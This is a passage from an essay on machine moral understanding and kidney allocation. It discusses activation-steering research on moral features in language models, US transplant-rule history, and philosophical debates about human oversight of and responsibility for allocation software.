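They then measured how far each new text's activations pointed in the direction of $v$, using Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral concern. In all seven models that had been trained only to predict text, each of the five directions helped to identify the posts with the matching label. Later training strengthened some of these directions and weakened others, but didn't create them.

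The separation was real but could be weak. The reported minimum score is about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, so the weakest direction would rank a matching post above a non-matching one only slightly more than half the time.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what a model does. They changed its activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral values:

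$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The model's answers expressed more of the chosen concern when $\alpha$ was positive and less when it was negative. This worked in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. Some models also had more specific features. One version of Llama, for instance, had separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

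This is evidence against the simplest version of the view that models only repeat moral words. They have internal states that distinguish kinds of moral concern and help produce their answers, much as Othello-GPT has states that represent the squares of a board. But a model can have a state that tracks care without understanding well why care matters. For example, a state that responds to discussions of suffering might raise the rating of every answer that mentions suffering, including bad ones.

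A more direct test would apply the same method to a particular explanation. Suppose a model recommends one of two patients for a kidney and gives her greater suffering on dialysis as the reason. Researchers could suppress the model's features for physical suffering and repeat the question. If it made the same recommendation with equal confidence, her suffering probably didn't lead to the original one. If it switched to the other patient, and did the same in other cases where suffering was the deciding fact, researchers would have good reason to believe its explanation. Sauter and Schirmer have done something close to this with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. By changing its activations, they made it respond more or less to suffering, benefits and family ties in their dilemmas.

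### If understanding requires feeling

Suppose a future model passes all of these tests. It notices relevant facts in unfamiliar cases, asks for missing information and changes its answer only for good reasons, and its internal states show that the reasons it gives are the ones that led to its answers. On Semler's view, that would be strong evidence of moral understanding, because she thinks an agent can have all the abilities that such understanding requires without feeling anything.

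These tests would not satisfy Véliz, because Mary, the imaginary scientist who had never felt pain, could have passed them before her kidney stone. Researchers examining her brain would presumably have found states that represented other people's suffering and affected her decisions. Neither the tests nor the brain states would have revealed that she didn't know what pain was like.

Asking the model whether it feels anything wouldn't help much. People often write that they wince at descriptions of surgery, so a model trained on their writing may say the same even if it feels nothing. Its feature for physical suffering isn't conclusive either, because a model would need one just to predict what people write about pain.

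*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models lack moral competence if the term applies only to agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Semler and Véliz disagree about whether concern has to involve feeling, and better scores on moral tests won't resolve that disagreement.

A failed test can be more informative than a passed one. If a model's explanation for choosing a patient is that she was suffering, but it would have chosen her even if she weren't, the explanation is inaccurate. Semler and Véliz could agree on that without first deciding whether the model feels anything.

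## Whether the people around the program can supply the understanding

A kidney exchange may not need a program that understands moral reasons if the people who run the exchange understand them. A committee sets the rules, software applies them, and doctors and patients accept or refuse the result. On this view, the program is a tool, and the whole arrangement implements morality. Véliz calls algorithms "nothing but tools". Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, write that most people who have considered the matter think a human being must always be responsible for acting on a machine's output.

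This view is easier to defend than the systems reply to Searle, because it doesn't credit the arrangement with any understanding beyond what its members have. But it holds only if somebody who understands what is at stake can affect who gets the kidney.

### Ranking patients by years gained

The American rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors are a good test, because the people who made them left a long public record. In 2003 the national transplant network, OPTN, began to review rules that ranked patients mainly by how long they had waited. OPTN's 2012 *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* explains that some patients couldn't survive the wait, even though ranking by waiting time seemed fair. Kidneys that could have worked for decades often went to people with few years to live, while younger people got kidneys that soon wore out and had to have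 another transplant.

The committee's first idea was *life years from transplant*, or LYFT, which would rank patients by how many years they could expect to gain from a particular kidney. David Robinson, who wrote a book about the algorithm, told Marketplace's *Who gets a kidney transplant?* (2022) that the doctors wanted this. Critics objected that the youngest and healthiest patients would always come first, and that people whose health had suffered from social disadvantage, many of them in communities of colour, would lose out again. Hospitals objected that they couldn't keep everyone ready for surgery, because a patient's rank could change so much from one kidney to the next.

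The committee then considered giving priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) recounts how a patient with polycystic kidney disease, which usually destroys the kidneys slowly, objected to favouring the young. This patient had made their kidneys last longer through healthy habits, and would now rank lower because they reached the list at an older age. Others warned that matching by age might break the Age Discrimination Act, and the committee dropped the idea after consulting lawyers.

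The 2012 proposal was more modest. The 20% of adult patients expected to live longest after a transplant would get priority for the 20% of kidneys expected to last longest. The survival estimate used age, diabetes, any previous transplant and time on dialysis. Waiting time would still matter most for the other kidneys, and would now include time on dialysis before a patient joined the list. A past kidney donor who now needed a kidney would get points equal to four years of waiting, which looks like recognition of a claim. OPTN predicted that the changes would add 8,380 years of life annually. The new system started in late 2014.

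This history supports the view that people can supply the understanding. The patient with polycystic disease noticed an unfairness that the data didn't record. The final rule only partly met the objection, because age still affects who gets the best kidneys. But people also overlooked geography. Robinson found that the debate about fairness between groups drew attention away from it, although waits could be 20 times longer in one territory than in another. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over a system that would have given a lung from just across the state border to a less needy patient in New Jersey. The network later replaced the fixed territories with circles around the donor's hospital.

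### The next score and the doctor's refusal

The network now plans to replace the separate categories of kidney patient with a single score. HRSA's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), an update from the federal agency that oversees transplants, describes the score as a weighted sum of medical urgency, compatibility and other factors. The committee was still modelling the score and hadn't yet proposed a policy change. One person commented that the plan closely resembled LYFT, which the community had already rejected. Another, who was waiting for a transplant, begged the committee to go ahead without delay.

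Lungs already have a score of this kind, and its weights remain in dispute. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* reports that in October 2025 officials found more lungs going to patients out of the official order. The network's board voted in November to change the weights. In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups formally asked for clarification of recent policy changes. In July hospitals and patients were still sending HRSA objections to the vote.

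Even how precise a score should be can be a moral question. Robinson told Marketplace that data scientists at UNOS, which ran the system, asked him how many decimal places to use. They could calculate fifteen, and he thought they should use them all, until they explained that such tiny differences don't show that one patient would benefit more than another. Ranking patients by those differences would mean choosing between two equally good candidates while appearing to have a medical reason.

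After the program has ranked the patients, the network offers the kidney to the first patient's medical team. The team can decline, for example because the patient is unwell that week or because they expect a better kidney soon. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) reports that they have to decide quickly, and that a refused kidney goes to the next candidate. So someone who knows the patient considers each offer. But hospitals differ greatly in how they use this power. One large study found a 16-fold difference between centres in how fast patients got a kidney, partly because some surgeons have more experience with kidneys that have extra arteries or come from older donors. Two patients with the same rank at different hospitals can therefore have very different chances of getting a kidney, however carefully the committee chose the ranking.

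The understanding is also divided among different people. Committee members know why they chose the rules, but they don't consider each patient. The surgeon knows her patient, but she can't move him up the list by refusing an offer. If she learns that he once missed out on a kidney because a blood sample was mislabelled, she needs some way to tell people who can act on it. A right of appeal, like the one proposed for the British liver scheme, would help.

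### Too many matchings to judge

Conitzer (2024) gives several reasons for letting software make decisions with a moral component in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* A self-driving car may have to brake or swerve before its passenger can react. A website may decide millions of times a day whether to show someone a sensitive advertisement. A program can't take a bribe, and people can test it for bias on as many cases as they like. He adds that in kidney exchange, the moral choice is closely connected to a search that people can't carry out.

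Imagine a pool made up of twenty copies of the three-pair graph, each with two type B patients competing for one place. Every group has two best solutions, so the pool has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, matchings that all produce forty transplants. A committee that spent one minute on each, day and night, would need two years. (It could of course decide the groups one by one, but in a real pool the choices overlap and it couldn't separate them like this.)

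If the program offers the committee a shortlist, the committee may still decide only a few of the cases. Eight matchings, for example, might differ only in the last three groups, because three choices between two patients make eight combinations. The committee would then choose who gets a kidney in those three groups, but the order of the file would already have determined who gets one in the other seventeen. A shortlist of the matchings with the most transplants would also leave out a matching with 39 transplants, even if that matching included a patient who might never get another chance.

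The committee could ask for eight matchings that differ as much as possible, but it would have to specify which differences matter. Otherwise the program might vary the patients' home towns but give every disputed kidney to the younger patient in all eight. Conitzer concludes that unless the program does some moral reasoning of its own, nobody can be sure that the shortlist includes even a good option.

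### Rules beforehand and audits afterwards

A defender of the tool view can reply that people don't need to judge every matching. They can choose the objective before the program runs and check a sample of its decisions afterwards.

To choose an objective well, people need to know what its effects would be, and faster simulation has made these easier to learn. The kidney committee ran a little over fifty simulations in its nine years of work before the 2012 proposal. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. They simulated thousands of policies and built a website where committee members could explore the results. A member who can't say what weight age should have may still recognise an unacceptable result when she sees how long older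 patients would wait. Conitzer's problem also arises here, since software helps to find the policies worth looking at, but it is milder because a few totals can describe a policy fairly well, whereas a matching is a list of particular people.

Reviewing a sample of decisions works best when each one matters little. One badly chosen advertisement does limited harm, and a pattern will show up across thousands. But a better rule next year can't help a patient who has already died waiting for a kidney. Conitzer accepts that people should review important decisions more often, which for kidneys probably means reviewing all of them. An exchange can do this because the program only proposes transplants, which staff can review before anyone operates.

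He also suggests comparing the program's choice with one that people have made. This is a weak test for a kidney exchange, since a matching made by hand would probably include fewer transplants. The program could easily arrange more and still break ties unfairly. Auditors would learn more by running the program a hundred times and shuffling the input file before each run. If a different patient gets the kidney when only the order has changed, the outcome depended on file order and not on anyone's decision.

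Reviewers need the power to overrule bad decisions, but that power can let favouritism back in. Conitzer proposes requiring a large majority of the reviewers to agree. With such safeguards, people can answer most of his objection when they can foresee what will matter. When they can't, as with the mislabelled blood sample, somebody has to hear about the problem in time.

### How people and programs influence each other

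Human review is worth less if the program sways the reviewers. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) told people that an AI had assessed their moral values, when in fact the researchers had assigned the assessments at random. The participants were then asked to choose between two kidney patients, one who would live longer with the kidney and one who had more dependents.

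In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, read the assessment and made the same choices again. Reading the assessment had no detectable effect, perhaps because they had already settled on a rule. In the other two studies, people read the assessment before choosing. The table shows how often they favoured the patient who would live longer.

| What people read first | Second study (322 people) | Third study (369 people) |
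|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: you care more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| "Expert psychologists": you care more about life expectancy | not tested | 60% |

The evidence for the AI's influence is weak. The rise from 45 to 56% narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the rise from 40 to 45% fell well short of it. Only the supposed psychologists had a clear effect. The assessments also described the participants rather than recommending a patient.

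*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports a more worrying experiment, in which 165 people responded to moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against generally accepted moral norms. An AI that explained its answers influenced people about as much as a human majority did. A committee that reads a program's well-written reasons before forming a view may therefore add little independent judgment. Its members could write down their own views first.

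People's willingness to hand over decisions also depends on what they are used to. For *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (2018), Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 296 people recruited online whether humans or computers should make 18 kinds of decision. People tended to prefer computers if they thought computers were good at complicated tasks, or if they had heard of computers making the decision in question. Age, personality and being told that a human could override the computer made no consistent difference.

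The researchers then had 177 people read a short article about kidney exchange. On average, this moved them half a point towards computers on a five-point scale, and even a version that only mentioned computers as a possibility had some effect. In a further study, people who imagined hearing that exchanges already used computers moved 0.78 points towards them. When the description added that nobody yet knew whether computers did better, people moved 0.29 points towards humans. Those who moved towards computers may have assumed that hospitals wouldn't use something that didn't work. If so, public acceptance of a matching program is poor evidence that anyone has examined it.

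### The surgeon at 3 a.m.

People's judgment can be poor too. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and told that a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, couldn't look at their charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. Ethics committees have more time, but their members may not read everything or may agree with whoever speaks most confidently.

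Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose an AI that predicts what the surgeon would decide if he were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. It would learn from hundreds of his earlier choices between imaginary patients. As in Freedman and colleagues' hybrid method, people would decide beforehand which facts could count.

They would look for errors by varying the questions. If the surgeon changes his answer when he learns more about a patient's prospects, and agrees that the new information is relevant, his earlier answer depended on ignorance. If he gives great weight to dependents when he sees nine facts about each patient but not when he sees three, the extra facts may have confused him. These tests are meant to hold him to his own standards. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned similarly in 1976 when he argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

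The surgeon would still decide. If the AI's choice matched his, he could be more confident, and if it differed, he would have a reason to stop and think, or to ask the ethics committee if there was time. This comparison could be very good at exposing favouritism. A surgeon who wants to choose a patient he likes might find that he has nearly always chosen the other kind of patient when he knew neither of them.

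Separating confusion from good judgment is harder. Someone who gives weight to dependents only when he sees nine facts may have lost track of the facts, or one of them may have made the dependents matter more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the two can be difficult to tell apart. Correcting good judgment by mistake would remove the kind of sensitivity that McDowell describes. The AI also could not warn the surgeon about a fact that neither of them has.

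Critics also fear that doctors who rely on such a system will lose the skill of judging for themselves. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this danger overblown and think fewer moral mistakes would outweigh it, but they don't give evidence for either claim. The risk seems smaller if the surgeon decides before he sees the prediction, as he does in their example, though at 3 a.m. he might be tempted to look first.

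### Who can stand behind a moral judgment?

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) describes someone who gives in to that temptation. Adam's father is in a coma. With intensive treatment he would probably live for another ten years in poorer health, but if he isn't treated, his organs could save three people. Adam doesn't know what to do, so he consults an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps well.

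Most readers will feel that Adam has avoided something he had to face. Nobody thinks this of Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage, or of Charles, who lets a good mechanic diagnose his car. Sparrow, who draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference roughly as follows:

1. A moral decision belongs to the particular person who faces it. Others can advise him, but they can't make it for him, and any remorse will be about what he did.
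2. The weight of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. We listen to someone whose life shows that she understands what is at stake and who stands behind her words.
3. A machine has no such life, and no face or body that could show whether it felt remorse.
4. Therefore, a machine can neither make a moral decision nor advise with moral authority. Responsibility falls on the people who design and use it.

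Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies with a different version of the story. An AI called Hal has been Adam's companion for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is distressed and running out of time, and nobody else knows his values so well. Hal offers to advise him, and Adam accepts, knowing the decision will still be his. This seems much less objectionable, and suggests that the original Adam's mistake was to treat the app's answer as final. Gogoshin also points out that a moral message printed on a tea towel can be worth taking seriously, even if we know nothing about who wrote it.

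Hal's role is close to the one Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have in mind. A surgeon who learns what he would probably say after a night's sleep has learned something about himself, and he doesn't need to regard the machine as wise. Sparrow could accept that, since he allows that we can learn from a machine as we do from a book. He would object if the surgeon chose a patient because the AI recommended that patient and then felt that the guilt belonged to the computer, as one of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees hoped to feel.

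The claim that a moral decision belongs to one person fits Adam better than it fits a kidney exchange, because Adam's love for his father is part of his problem. When strangers compete for a kidney, we don't want the answer to depend on the life history of whoever is on duty, and a committee adopts rules partly to prevent that. But Sparrow's point about standing behind one's words still applies to the rules, because someone has to be willing to tell a patient "we chose these rules" and explain why.

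Sparrow and Flenady extend the argument to factual claims. They compare a machine's output to the words of a parrot trained to say "That is red" when it sees something red. The parrot may be reliable, but it can't answer for what it says. They hold that a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if a person vouches for it. That requirement seems too strong, since a smoke alarm gives you a reason to leave the building even if you have no idea who made it. They do allow that we can draw conclusions from a reliable parrot, but then we are responsible for those conclusions.

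The idea of vouching is still useful for a matching program. An engineer who has tested the solver can vouch that it finds the matching with the most points. She needn't be able to retrace every step, because Sparrow and Flenady accept a long record of reliable results as a basis for vouching. She can't vouch for the points themselves, which are the committee's responsibility. It would also be unfair to blame a coordinator for an error she couldn't have detected, just because she was the last to approve the list.

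### What a patient without a kidney can ask

Suppose the patient in pair 3 learns that the other type B patient got the kidney. She can ask whether the exchange had the right facts about her, and her hospital and the laboratory can check. If she asks what put the other patient ahead, the staff can rerun the program with one thing changed each time, such as a longer wait or a different place in the file, until it gives her the kidney. If she asks why the deciding fact has so much weight, only the people who chose the rules can properly answer. They should be able to tell her which alternatives they rejected and why, as OPTN did in 2012.

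A patient waiting for a deceased donor's kidney can also ask her surgeon which offers the hospital tends to refuse, and why other hospitals transplant patients faster. Allyson Hart, who helped design public tools for comparing hospitals, told ABC News that this conversation is sometimes enough to make a hospital accept more kidneys.

With so many people involved, each can refer the patient to someone else. American adults who weren't yet on dialysis could start collecting waiting time once their measured kidney function fell to 20 or below. For years, many laboratories adjusted the results of Black patients upwards. If the adjustment turned 18 into 21, a patient had to wait for her kidneys to get worse before her waiting time began. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports on a proposed class action that accuses UNOS of encouraging hospitals to use the adjustment.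 UNOS has asked to leave the case, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how to calculate kidney function. That may be a good legal defence, but a hospital could also say that it used the standard formula, and the people who wrote the formula could say that they don't allocate kidneys.

The network has since given waiting time back to Black patients who lost it because of the adjustment, as ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates* describes. This goes further than correcting the formula for future patients.

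The staff may have no good answer when a patient asks why she was not matched. If the patient in pair 3 lost a fair lottery, the staff can tell her that she had the same chance as the other patient. If she lost because her pair came third in the file, nobody can justify that to her, but someone can apologise and add a lottery before the next round.
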